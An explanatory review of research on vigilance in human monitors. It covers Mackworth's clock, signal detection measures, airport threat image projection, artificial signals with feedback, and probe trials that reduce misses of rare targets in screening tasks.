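# Artificial errors and catch trials for keeping human monitors vigilant

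## Why monitors miss rare events and what a test event is

A test event, also called a catch trial or injected signal, is a fake target, fault or error that someone deliberately inserts into live work to find out whether the person monitoring it notices. The work can be radar watching, factory inspection or, more recently, the checking of text and computer code that AI systems produce. The best-known example comes from airports, where security screeners look at X-ray images of thousands of bags and may work for years without seeing a real bomb. To test them, software adds a stored image of a bomb to the X-ray of a harmless bag. If the screener reports a threat, a message explains that the bomb was fake, its image disappears, and the screener checks the bag again before the belt moves on. If the screener lets the bag pass, a message reports the miss. Airports call this threat image projection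 (TIP).

Human monitors are given artificial errors and catch trials because people are bad at watching for rare events. Psychologists have known this since the Second World War.

### Mackworth's clock and the vigilance decrement

British airborne radar observers flew long wartime patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their scopes for the blips that marked German submarines. They were thoroughly trained and had an obvious motive to do well, but *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on monitoring by tank crews, reports that they missed more and more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

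Mackworth's answer was a simple task as tedious as watching radar. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* describes a 6-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface in equal jumps, one per second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Shalev gives 12 skips in 20 minutes, but Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. At one jump per second, skips were 1 percent of all jumps by the first account and about 0.7 percent by the second.

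Detection fell within the first half hour of a two-hour session and did not recover. Shalev calls the fall drastic. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a drop of about 10 percent after 30 minutes and a slower decline after that. This decline in detection over a period of monitoring is called the vigilance decrement.

Mackworth also tried ways of interrupting the decline in detection. People who worked two half-hour sessions separated by a half-hour break recovered completely. Others kept watch for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. They received only one call, after an hour, in which they were encouraged to try harder. Their detection then rose sharply, although waiting for the call had lowered their performance overall. Another group had a second display, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Briefing them to expect more signals at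 that point had no effect.

Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted the results of 37 studies with simple visual signals on common graphs. On average, the percentage of signals detected fell by about ten points during a watch. Half of that loss came within 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. The estimate is rough, because few of the studies had measured detection before the watch began, and Teichner had to use the best score from the first 30 minutes as each study's starting level. About as many studies lost more than ten points as lost less. Teichner also set aside experiments with a continuously sweeping clock hand, where losses were usually far larger, and suspected that tired eyes were the reason. Under especially demanding conditions, detection can begin to fall within the first few minutes.

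Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, point out that individual people often do not follow the smooth curve seen in groups, which is steep at first and then flatter. They also report a more basic objection from the psychologist Peter Hancock, who argues that laboratories create the decrement by forcing people to keep a watch they would never choose to keep. They reply that drivers of automated cars, in realistic conditions, also get worse at detecting critical events over time, as do people doing surveillance and military monitoring. But in one study of mammogram reading, where a miss could mean an undetected cancer, readers did not get worse at picking out the signs.

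### Hits, false alarms and d′

A monitor can't be judged only by the share of targets found, because a screener who reports every bag will find every bomb. Signal detection theory therefore sorts responses into four kinds. A hit is reporting a target that is present, and a miss is failing to report one. A false alarm is reporting a target in a harmless item, and a correct rejection is letting a harmless item pass.

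According to the theory, which Gawron (2019) explains in *The Watching*, every item produces some amount of evidence in the observer's mind. Targets tend to produce more than harmless items do, but if each is drawn as a bell curve, the two curves overlap in the middle, where the evidence could have come from either. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence a person requires before reporting a target.

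Suppose a monitor looks at 1,000 items in the first half hour of a shift, and 50 of them contain a target.

| | Monitor reports a target | Monitor reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | 40 hits | 10 misses | 50 |
| No target | 19 false alarms | 931 correct rejections | 950 |

The hit rate is 40/50, or 0.80, and the false-alarm rate is 19/950, or 0.02. To get d′, one converts each rate into a position on the standard bell curve (its z-score, available in any spreadsheet) and subtracts:

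d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.842 − (−2.054) ≈ 2.90

The criterion is calculated from the same two numbers. One common measure, c, is the average of the two z-scores with its sign reversed. Here c is 0.61, and a higher value means more reluctance to report.

Now suppose that in the last half hour, with the same mix of items, the monitor scores 30 hits and 4 false alarms. The hit rate has dropped from 80 to 60 percent, but d′ is almost unchanged at 2.89, while c has risen to 1.19. The monitor distinguishes targets from harmless items as well as before but has become less willing to say yes. From the hit rate alone, this change could be mistaken for failing eyesight or a wandering mind. If the false alarms had stayed at 19, the same loss of hits would have lowered d′ to 2.31, indicating a loss of sensitivity.

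A stricter criterion need not be a mistake. Many papers express the criterion as β, the ratio between the two curves' heights at the cut-off point, and Gawron gives a formula for its best value:

best β = (harmless items ÷ targets) × (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

With 950 harmless items and 50 targets, the first term is 19. If the values and costs balance, the best β is also 19. The imaginary monitor's β started at about 6, which made the monitor too ready to report, and ended at about 31, which made it too reluctant. If hits and misses matter ten times as much as the other two outcomes, the best β drops to 1.9, and the monitor was too strict from start to finish. Rarer targets therefore call for a stricter criterion, but an employer can also shift the best criterion by changing the value of a hit or the cost of a miss.

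Psychologists have argued about the cause of the vigilance decrement since 1963, when one pair of researchers attributed it to a change in criterion and another pair to a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of work, traces the dispute. By 1977 a stricter criterion was the consistent finding, but in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues challenged that kind of result on arithmetical grounds. Most monitors make almost no false alarms. When someone who makes none becomes more cautious, only their hits can fall, so the calculated d′ drops even though their sensitivity hasn't changed. Small counts also make d′ unstable. In the example above, two false alarms instead of one would change it by 0.2.

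To test this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and gave some of them lures, words for animals without four legs, which tempted them into false alarms. When the analysis included only targets and lures, the criterion still shifted but sensitivity did not decline. A later analysis by another group, which did not use the usual formula, found some loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, meaning moments when the person was not attending. Hemmerich and colleagues note that follow-up studies with the same approach have confirmed only the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses.

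The stricter criterion is therefore the best-supported part of the decrement, followed by lapses, while the evidence on sensitivity is unsettled. This is fairly good news for anyone designing a remedy, because reluctance to report signals and inattention are probably easier to change than sensitivity. Training may cause some of this reluctance. Trainees usually see many signals in a short time, so they come to expect too many and lower their expectations once they are on watch. Gawron reports that newly trained operators showed a smaller decrement when their training had contained few signals.

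### Why a reliable machine makes its monitor less watchful

People who watch a screen for rare faults in experiments report that it takes a lot of mental effort. In *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, Grier, Warm and colleagues had 64 students act as quality inspectors for 50 minutes. Images of parts appeared 20 times a minute, each for a fifth of a second, and 5 percent of the parts were damaged. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts, and the other half pressed it for good ones, a routine other researchers had designed to encourage mindless responding. Detection fell in both groups, and both rated the mental workload near the upper end of the scale, far above the ratings other students gave to sorting cards. People can work hard at a task and still have wandering thoughts, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which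 people report more of them as a task goes on.

Monitors gain little from the effort of checking a reliable machine. If an automated system is right 999 times in 1,000, then 999 careful checks out of 1,000 find nothing wrong, and the monitor learns to expect no fault. Gawron describes a vicious circle that can follow. People judge how common faults are partly by how often they themselves report one, so each miss makes faults seem rarer. They then require stronger evidence before reporting one, and so miss more. Someone who once had to look at the process in order to control it now only supervises. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. It can mean overlooking a fault that the system did not flag, or following its wrong advice despite plainly visible contrary evidence. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it does not need a long watch, and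 a reviewer can approve even the first item of the morning on trust.

### The five steps of a test event and its four purposes

A test event has five stages: insertion, response, disclosure, removal and recording. Whoever inserts the fake puts it where a real target could plausibly occur, doesn't tell the monitor when, and keeps the right answer on file. In monitoring experiments since the 1950s, the fake has been an artificial signal, such as an extra flash or blip. In review work, it is a planted error, such as a wrong figure in a document or a known bug in a code change.

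The monitor then responds. Doing nothing counts as a response, so the designer has to decide how long to wait before recording a miss. The monitor must treat the event as real until disclosure, the moment when they learn that it was a test and, in most designs, whether their response was right. Psychologists call being told whether the response was right "feedback", or "knowledge of results" in older papers.

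Removal means taking the planted error out of the work after the test. This is easy at an X-ray machine, because the fake bomb appears only in the image. A planted error in a contract or a piece of software is a real error until somebody removes it, and the danger is greatest when the reviewer has missed it. The record stores what the test was, when it came and how the monitor responded. It takes a few hundred events to start to estimate a monitor's hit rate.

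Organisations run this cycle for several purposes, and the same design will not serve all of them equally well. One purpose is to keep people alert. If one item in 10,000 has a real fault and one in 100 carries a test, the monitor has something to find about a hundred times as often. Another is training, since each test shows the monitor what a target looks like, and immediate disclosure corrects a miss while the monitor still remembers the item. A third is measurement, which is often the hardest to achieve any other way. Nobody can count the misses in live work, because an undetected target is recorded as harmless, but misses on test events can be counted because the answers are known. The measurement is only reliable if the tests resemble real targets, and a designer who wants alert monitors may prefer tests that are more frequent and more obvious than any real target. The last purpose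 is to give people a reason to check. Monitors who know that a test may come, and that a supervisor will see the result, have something to gain from careful work on the many days when there is no real fault to find. In Gawron's formula, this raises the value of a hit and the penalty for a miss.

Gawron's remedies for the vigilance decrement include knowledge of results and regular exposure to sample signals. She considers both difficult to provide in the real world, but a test event provides both. She also lists "introducing false signals", though she likens it to crying wolf and warns that it can give operators a wrong idea of the state of the system. She notes that false signals were originally meant to stimulate people who had too little to do. The workload research contradicts the idea that monitors have too little to do. If they are already straining, extra signals that serve only as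 stimulation may add to the strain, so the case for test events has to rest more on feedback, measurement and incentives.

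## What made artificial signals work in monitoring experiments

Garvey, Taylor and Newlin, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, tested artificial signals in 1959 and reported the results in *The Use of "Artificial Signals" to Enhance Monitoring Performance*. C. H. Baker's *Maintaining the Level of Vigilance by Means of Artificial Signals* followed a year later. In the Navy study, nobody could tell the artificial signals from the real ones, and people who received them detected more of the real ones. Bergum and Lehr (1963), in *Vigilance Performance as a Function of Task and Environmental Variables*, found this unsurprising, because adding signals that monitors can't tell from real ones is the same as raising the number of signals, which researchers already knew sometimes helps. The Navy result therefore left open whether artificial signals have any benefit beyond making signals more frequent.

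### Wilkinson's five conditions

R. T. Wilkinson tested separately what might make artificial signals effective in *Artificial "Signals" as an Aid to an Inspection Task* (1964). According to Reece's *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks* (1973), people listened to tones against white noise for an hour a day on five days and had to tell 0.5-second tones from 0.37-second tones. Every hour contained eight real signals. Three of the days had no artificial signals, and on the other two each person worked under one of four conditions in which Wilkinson added 40 artificial signals.

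| Artificial signals | Feedback | Real signals detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 40% |
| Identical to real signals | None | 47% |
| Different from real signals | Full | 62% |
| Identical to real signals | Reduced | 72% |
| Identical to real signals | Full | 90% |

Listeners caught about three of the eight real signals in an hour without help, and about seven when they were given artificial signals identical to the real ones and full feedback. The extra signals alone accounted for little of this improvement. Adding 40 of them without feedback gave listeners six times as many signals to find, but raised detection by only seven percentage points. Full feedback with the same signals added another 43 points, and reduced feedback added a little more than half of that.

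Resemblance accounts for the difference between 90 and 62 percent. In both conditions people got 40 artificial signals with full feedback, but in the weaker one the artificial signals were tones of 0.66 seconds, a length that no real signal had. Different signals with feedback still did better than identical signals without it. (Reece has this part of the result the wrong way round, and credits the different tones with the greater benefit.)

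Wilkinson did not test feedback on the eight real signals alone, so his figures can't show how much it would have helped. This matters less for live work, where feedback is possible only on the test events.

Listeners also made more false alarms when there were artificial signals. Reece reports the conclusion that their criterion had become more lenient. This could easily explain the rise in hits from 40 to 47 percent, but is much less likely to explain the rise to 90 percent. If, for example, listeners at first wrongly reported 1 percent of the harmless tones and their sensitivity never changed, a criterion lenient enough for 47 percent hits would raise false alarms to only about 1.6 percent, but one lenient enough for 90 percent hits would raise them to about 21 percent. If false alarms started at 0.1 percent, they would have to rise about sixtyfold, to 6 percent. Unless Wilkinson's listeners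 reported harmless tones that often, feedback must also have helped them to hear the difference or to listen more steadily.

### What happens when the artificial signals look different

Bergum and Lehr suspected that extra stimulation alone would not help people detect real signals. In their Experiment X, National Guard trainees sat in soundproof booths and watched a ring of 20 red lamps that lit up in sequence. A signal was a lamp that failed to light, which happened 12 times an hour. The trainees watched for 135 minutes without a break.

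Twenty trainees had only this task. Forty others also had to respond to a much brighter light in the middle of the ring, which came on 12 times an hour for half of them and six times an hour for the rest. A final 20 heard a loud tone six times an hour and had to press their button to stop it. These false signals did not help. Detection of the failed lamps declined in every group, and the trainees with false signals did slightly worse than those without, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. Bergum and Lehr compare the false signals to a second task that competes with the first. A trainee could notice a bright light or a loud tone without paying any attention to the ring of lamps.

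The false signals in Experiment X neither resembled the real ones nor came with feedback, so we can't tell whether one or both of these caused the failure. In a separate experiment, Bergum and Lehr tried feedback without artificial signals. Trainees saw a green light after a hit and a red light after a miss, for all signals, a random half of them, or none. Detection was best with full feedback and worst with none, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 20 people in each group and widely varying scores among those who got no feedback, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even full feedback was infrequent, because there were only 12 signals in an hour. Wilkinson's artificial signals created 40 more occasions for feedback, which may have been their most useful effect.

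Prakash (2000), in *Experimental analysis of artificial signal type and performance feedback delivery schedule*, tested resemblance and feedback together. Eighty-two university students did a two-hour monitoring task with a real-signal probability of 2 percent. In conditions that included artificial signals, their probability was 8 percent, and they were either identical to the real ones or distinctly different. Some came with immediate feedback from the machine. Identical signals improved the detection of real ones, which agrees with Wilkinson. Feedback significantly affected false alarms but not hits. Presumably it reduced false alarms, since Prakash concludes that immediate feedback can improve performance. This conflicts with Wilkinson's finding that feedback made the largest difference to hits.

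Reece's own experiment looks like an exception to both findings. Students watched for an hour, with ten people in each condition. They saw a line every few seconds and pressed a button when it was 3.1 centimetres long instead of 3 (3.2 for those who couldn't see the smaller difference). In one condition, there were four real signals in every quarter of an hour. In another, the number rose to seven in the third quarter and ten in the fourth. The remaining students had four real signals in each quarter, plus three artificial signals in the third and five in the fourth. The artificial signals were lines 2 millimetres longer than the real ones, and the students were supposed to ignore them. The students got no feedback.

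When the number of signals stayed the same, the hit rate fell significantly between the first and last quarters. It did not fall significantly with more real signals or with artificial ones. The students' criterion for reporting a signal rose throughout the hour in the unchanged condition but levelled off after the second quarter in the others. So the artificial signals seem to have prevented some of the growing reluctance to report, even though they differed from the real ones, needed no response and brought no feedback.

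The result is weaker than it first appears because Reece tested whether each group declined, not whether the groups declined by different amounts, and a test with ten people can easily miss a modest decline. In the group with artificial signals, d′ fell from 2.40 to 2.12, a larger drop than in the unchanged condition, though both drops were within the margin of error. The experiment also measures something different from Wilkinson's, because a hit rate can be steady without being high.

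Reece's results can be reconciled with those of Experiment X. Her students had to examine the artificial lines carefully to decide that they were too long, and the lines appeared where the real signals did. The bright light in the middle of a ring of lamps in Experiment X didn't require such careful examination. An artificial signal may therefore not need to be a perfect copy, provided that monitors have to look and judge as they would with a real one. Reece also cites a 1965 study by Budin in which a few dummy signals kept performance steady but a large number made the decline worse.

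### Five experiments with sonar displays

Sonar operators watch for rare signals that are weak or brief, and they usually get no feedback. Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, added artificial signals to such a task and told people how they were performing. They measured how long people took to detect a target. Detection improved markedly in each of the first four experiments, and the advantage generally increased with time on watch. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefits with trained sonar operators and prototype displays for an advanced sonar system.

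Mackie and colleagues also tested whether a higher rate of signals explained the gain, and found that it did not. That deals with the objection Bergum and Lehr raised to the Navy study three decades earlier. But the sonar researchers report the combined effect of artificial signals and feedback, so Wilkinson's experiment remains the better guide to how much each contributes.

Their analysis showed that people improved partly because they required less evidence before reporting a target and partly because they became more efficient at detecting one. False alarms increased modestly, which the researchers considered tolerable given how much sooner people found targets. People usually soon recognised a false alarm and reported it as such. This may be easier in sonar, where an operator can keep watching a doubtful contact, than in work where each item passes once.

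People also spent significantly more time looking at the search display when they received artificial signals and feedback. This is a simple explanation for some of the gain, since people have to look at the display to detect a target. It can't explain Wilkinson's result, because his signals were sounds, which listeners could hear wherever they looked. But the same treatment may have helped his listeners keep paying attention to the tones.

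### Arousal, expectation, motivation and learning

According to arousal theory, monotony makes people less alert, and extra stimulation should restore their performance. Reece cites a supporting experiment in which people watching for a visual signal did better with varied background sounds than with constant noise. But the lights and tones in Experiment X, a direct test of stimulation, brought no improvement, and Wilkinson's 40 extra signals helped little without feedback. Arousal theory is more useful for explaining why a rest restores detection than why artificial signals work.

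Expectation theory is based on the monitor's estimate of how common signals are. Gawron describes a vicious circle in which every miss lowers this estimate. Artificial signals can interrupt the circle by making signals more common, and feedback can help by revealing signals the monitor missed. The steadier criterion in Reece's experiment and the extra false alarms in Wilkinson's both fit this theory.

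Expectation probably can't explain the size of Wilkinson's effect, though. A listener with no artificial signals would have noticed about three signals an hour. If people detected artificial signals as often as real ones, a listener with 40 identical artificial signals and no feedback would have noticed about 23. This sevenfold increase in the apparent number of signals came with a gain of seven points. Full feedback could at most have raised the apparent number from 23 to 48, yet it came with a gain of 43 points.

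People's expectations about how often signals occur also persist after the frequency changes. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people trained with frequent signals later detected more than people trained with rare ones, whatever the frequency in the test. However, Reece reports that in Colquhoun and Baddeley's work, detection declined most over the watch when signal frequency changed between training and test. An operator whose employer suddenly stopped the artificial signals might therefore start the next watch well but then decline faster than before.

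Feedback may help by teaching people what a signal looks or sounds like, or by making them try harder. Bergum and Lehr favoured motivation as the explanation. In their experiments, trainees detected far more signals when an officer or sergeant visited about four times during the watch, and learning seemed to play almost no part once people could recognise the signals. But the visitors also pointed out missed signals, so the supervision included some feedback.

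Wilkinson's figures give some support to both explanations. People who received feedback on tones of the wrong length did 22 points better than with no artificial signals, plausibly because they tried harder, since such feedback can't teach much about the real signal. With artificial signals identical to the real ones and the same feedback, they did another 28 points better. Some of that gain could come from learning, or from expectation, since listeners who can recognise the artificial signals still know that real ones are rare. Reminding people what a signal looks like seems to do little. Reece describes an experiment by Baker and O'Hanlon in which people who saw a reference display containing signals had no better average detection than people who never saw it. In one condition the display appeared only once every half hour, which may have been too seldom to matter.

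Diaz and Hancock (2025), in *Knowledge of Results (KR) and Vigilance*, tried to separate the effect of feedback's information from its effect on motivation. They analysed results from 119 people who watched two-digit numbers for 30 minutes and pressed a key when the digits were equal or differed by one. Some people received the words "Hit", "Miss" or "False Alarm" together with their response time. Others saw a happy face after a hit and an angry one after an error. Three comparison groups saw a neutral face, the word "Saved" or nothing. Only the people told their result and response time responded faster than those who saw nothing, and no kind of feedback changed accuracy.

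Diaz and Hancock conclude that feedback works because of the quality of its information, but their experiment supports this only weakly. Performance improved during the half hour, so there was no vigilance decrement to remedy, and they suspect that the task was too easy to reveal differences. People who saw the faces did not report more motivation than the others, so the experiment may not have tested motivation properly. And since the detailed feedback included response times, people may simply have set themselves a target for speed. Diaz and Hancock mention a review of earlier work in which feedback on accuracy tended to improve accuracy and slow people down, while feedback on speed had the opposite effect. A designer who wants fewer misses should presumably report misses and omit response times.

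If feedback works by teaching monitors, an employer can stop using artificial signals after training, but if it works by motivating them, the signals have to continue for as long as the work does. Bergum and Lehr found no lasting advantage when trainees who had received feedback for an hour went on to watch for 90 minutes without it, although the feedback had given them little advantage to begin with. Other researchers have found that the benefits of feedback in training do carry over to later tests. Researchers still disagreed about whether the benefits carry over to a different monitoring task when Szalma (1997) wrote *Intraclass and Interclass Transfer in Training for Vigilance*.

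### From a few hours in the laboratory to years of work

Wilkinson's listeners spent five hours in total on the task, and Prakash's students spent two. People who work with test events for years have time to become bored with the feedback or to learn the habits of whoever inserts the fakes. Some incentives stop working much sooner. When Bergum and Lehr paid trainees 20 cents for each signal they detected and deducted as much for each miss, the payment improved detection only for the first 20 minutes.

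Practice may also reduce the decline in detection that artificial signals are meant to prevent. In another of Reece's experiments, people listened for slightly louder tones in 90-minute sessions on five consecutive days. With a constant rate of signals, detection declined during the session on the first three days but not on the last two. Only eight people worked under those conditions, so this is no more than a hint that the decline in a single laboratory session partly reflects inexperience. If so, experienced operators would decline less, though they could still miss many targets throughout a shift.

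The laboratory watches also had more real signals than most monitoring jobs do. Wilkinson's listeners had eight an hour, so a signal they reported could well be real, whereas practically every bomb an airport screener sees will be a fake. It was also easy to make real and artificial signals identical in the laboratory, because the same equipment produced both. In actual monitoring jobs, small flaws in an inserted image can reveal that it is a test, and Wilkinson's 62 percent is then a better guide than his 90 percent.

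The last of the sonar experiments comes closest to real work because it tested trained operators on realistic displays. It and the four before it are good evidence that artificial signals with feedback can help professionals as well as students. In the sonar experiments, the benefit generally grew during a watch, which is encouraging for long shifts, but it could shrink over months as operators get used to the feedback and learn to recognise the artificial signals.

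## How frequent targets with feedback reduce misses of rare ones

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if the targets are no harder to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when one image in a hundred did (cited in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Unlike the vigilance decrement, the effect depends on how rare targets are, not on how long the watch has lasted. It occurs even when the image stays on the screen until the person decides.

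Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect in working radiologists, using what amounted to test events. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that they spread 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, through a hospital's normal workload over many months, with the radiologists' consent. Radiologists also read the same cases as a separate set, so that half the cases in that reading showed cancer. They missed 30 percent of the cancers in the normal workload and 12 percent in the separate set, according to a trade-press summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The two readings also differed in setting, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

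### The best criterion when targets are rare

Some of these misses are the price of a sensible policy. Gawron's formula for the best criterion becomes simpler if correct responses have a value of zero. With p for the prevalence, it is:

best β = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Suppose a monitor has a d′ of 2, one item in 1,000 contains a target, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The best β is then 999 ÷ 100, or about 10. If the harmless curve peaks at 0 and the target curve peaks at 2, the cut-off for a given β lies at d′/2 + (ln β)/d′, which here is 2.15. Only 1.6 percent of the harmless curve and 44 percent of the target curve lie above that point, so even a monitor who uses the best cut-off will miss more than half of the targets.

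Now suppose the employer puts test events into 19 of the harmless items in every 1,000. If the monitor can't tell tests from real targets, targets seem to occur in one item in 50. If the monitor also treats a missed test as seriously as a real miss, the best β is 0.49, which lowers the cut-off to 0.64.

| Test events per 1,000 items | Items with a real or fake target | Best β | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
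|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 1 in 200 | 1.99 | 74% | 9% |
| 19 | 1 in 50 | 0.49 | 91% | 26% |

The monitor's sensitivity (d′) is 2 in every row. Reaching 91 percent hits with the original 1.6 percent false alarms would require a d′ of about 3.5.

When targets become rare, real observers evidently grow more cautious about reporting them, but by less than the formula recommends. The best β rises 99-fold when prevalence falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. If Wolfe's volunteers in 2005 had followed the formula from their starting point of 7 percent misses, they would have missed 79 percent of the rare targets, assuming a d′ of 2, or 52 percent, assuming a d′ of 3. They actually missed 30 percent. Test events should therefore also bring fewer extra hits and false alarms than the table shows.

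### What Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007

In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues looked for a way to reduce misses of rare targets. Volunteers searching simulated X-rays of luggage missed about 20 percent of targets when half the bags contained one, and over 40 percent when 2 percent of the bags did.

Most of the remedies failed. Forcing people to take longer over each image did not reduce misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that adding a second searcher did not reduce them either, because when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Kunar and colleagues count the second searcher as a success, so the result is evidently open to interpretation. The team also tried displays with several targets, and searches for several categories of target, some more common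 than others.

Another experiment added frequent decoys to the search for a rare target. When people were looking for any tool, they found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44 percent of images did not help people detect a gun that appeared in 1 percent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists the decoys among the failures, though by Chen and Howe's account they partly succeeded, helping only when they were in the same category as the real target.

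The remedy that clearly worked was a series of high-prevalence bursts, short runs of images in which targets are common and people learn after each response whether they were right. After training on 300 images, half of them with targets, volunteers searched 1,000 images at 2 percent prevalence without feedback. Wolfe and colleagues interrupted this search with ten bursts of 40 images, half of them with targets. During the low-prevalence stretches, people no longer missed targets more often than they did during the bursts. They also made more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same. The bursts apparently kept them at the criterion that suits common targets.

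This method adds a lot of work. The practice bursts made up 400 of the 1,400 images, more than a quarter. They also have to be repeated, because the effect of a burst wears off over a few dozen trials, as Chen and Howe report from other experiments.

*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, published by Wolfe and three colleagues in 2013, found that these screeners missed rare targets too. A burst made them readier to report a threat, both during the burst and in the low-prevalence work that followed. Unlike the volunteers of 2007, they also became better at telling threats from harmless bags. An earlier study of people who read cervical smears for signs of cancer had found the same improvement. Chen and Howe suggest that a burst can raise d′ only in tasks where rarity had lowered it. That fits the three studies, but nobody knows in advance whether a given job is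 such a task.

Some effects of feedback may last much longer than a few dozen trials. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people used a phone app to judge whether pictures showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block of 80 pictures had melanoma in 50 or 20 percent of them and gave full feedback or none. *Just published*, a summary by the app's maker, Centaur Labs, reports that a block with feedback could influence people's criterion days later, when they next did a similar task. Seeing common melanomas during feedback made people readier to report one, and seeing rare melanomas made them more reluctant, so the lasting effect can go in either direction.

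### Why feedback can increase misses

Feedback on every item makes the low-prevalence effect worse. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with few targets to one in which about half the items had a target. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, and their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average. This shift is very large but probably overestimated, since the smaller studies reported the biggest shifts. It was about one standard deviation larger when people got feedback after every trial than when they got none.

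The likely explanation is that people learn from feedback how common targets are. If 2 percent of items contain a target, almost all the feedback an accurate observer gets, when every response receives it, confirms that there was no target. In a burst, half the feedback concerns a target. Without feedback, people have to guess the prevalence from their own responses, and Caruso and colleagues review several experiments that found little or no low-prevalence effect in that case. In a face-matching experiment, where the task was to notice when two photographs showed different people, misses increased as mismatches became rarer only when people received feedback. In another experiment, novices and experts searched for cancerous blood cells, and without feedback neither group became significantly less willing to report one when they were rare.

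This favors using test events. In live work, monitors can get feedback only on test events, and these all contain a target, so the feedback is biased towards targets and encourages monitors to expect them.

Schwark and colleagues produced the same bias with false feedback. Their participants searched for a letter among similar letters and received mostly accurate feedback, but after 20 percent of the trials without a target, they were told they had missed one. They then missed fewer real targets and made more false alarms. Participants also won and lost points for their answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false feedback.

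Kunar and colleagues removed the points and used mammograms. Sixty people without medical training each searched 500 images, 4 percent of which had a cancerous mass superimposed. After each block of images, the researchers told one group that most people miss 20 percent of cancers and that they were missing about 40 percent. A second group heard that they were missing about 16 percent, and a third heard nothing. The group told 40 percent missed fewer cancers than the other two groups, took longer to decide that an image was clear, and made more false alarms. Their d′ did not change significantly. Telling people that they were missing about 16 percent had no detectable effect.

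In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues told people that they were missing too many cancers and raising too many false alarms. Yet these people raised more false alarms than a control group without feedback, and did not miss significantly fewer cancers. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have failed to detect a modest reduction in misses.

False feedback would be hard to justify in real work, and hard to sustain with professionals who can check their results against later outcomes. Test events make it unnecessary because they produce real misses that monitors can be told about. Kunar and colleagues also found a way to reduce misses without false feedback or inserted targets. People who first read a passage on the harm done by wrong diagnoses missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral passage, with no detectable rise in false alarms.

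People also miss rare targets when they compare two items instead of searching a scene. When only 10 percent of face pairs were mismatches, people kept missing them even if they could correct their answers, had to rate their certainty or got a second look. Bethany Growns, a forensic psychologist interviewed in Prolific's *What does the low prevalence effect mean for forensic science?*, has studied the effect in novices and forensic science trainees comparing fingerprints.

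### Scattering test events through the work

A burst takes people away from their job. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether single test events scattered through the work would work as well. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10 percent of which contained a T. Halfway through, about half the students also got a burst of 50 displays with feedback, 25 of them with a T. The others got 50 test events at random points, each with a T that the feedback circled in red. Both groups found significantly more of the ordinary targets than in a comparison block without a burst or test events, and the two methods did not differ significantly. Scattered tests also let an employer follow a monitor's performance through the shift.

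The second experiment varied what the test events looked like. Students searched for either a T or an O. When all the test events showed the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. In other versions, students improved more at finding a letter when it made up a larger share of the test events. They improved only a little when it appeared in 20 percent of them, or 10 displays in a block of 200. In jobs where the real targets vary or are partly unknown, test events may therefore make people better at finding only the kinds of fault that their employer has thought of.

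Eye tracking in a third experiment, with 32 students, suggests that test events reduce misses by changing where people search. With test events, hits rose from 68 to 76 percent. Students missed a target without ever looking at it on 12.5 percent of target displays, down from 17.8 percent. They were no better at recognising a target once they had looked at it, and they did not inspect more items before giving up. In displays without a target, they looked first at items that resembled the more frequent test target, and this preference lasted for about 12 glances.

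Becker and colleagues then compared test events with and without feedback in 81 students. Hits rose from 69 to 74 percent overall with test events, and the size of the gain did not depend significantly on feedback. They conclude that test events work mainly by making targets seem more common. Wilkinson found the opposite with tones, where extra signals without feedback barely helped. The tasks may explain some of the disagreement, since Wilkinson's listeners had to make a fine distinction that feedback could teach, while anyone can recognise a T. The feedback group found more targets on average, but that average includes the block without test events or feedback, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, partly because a monitor who misses a test event and isn't told has no reason to think that targets are common.

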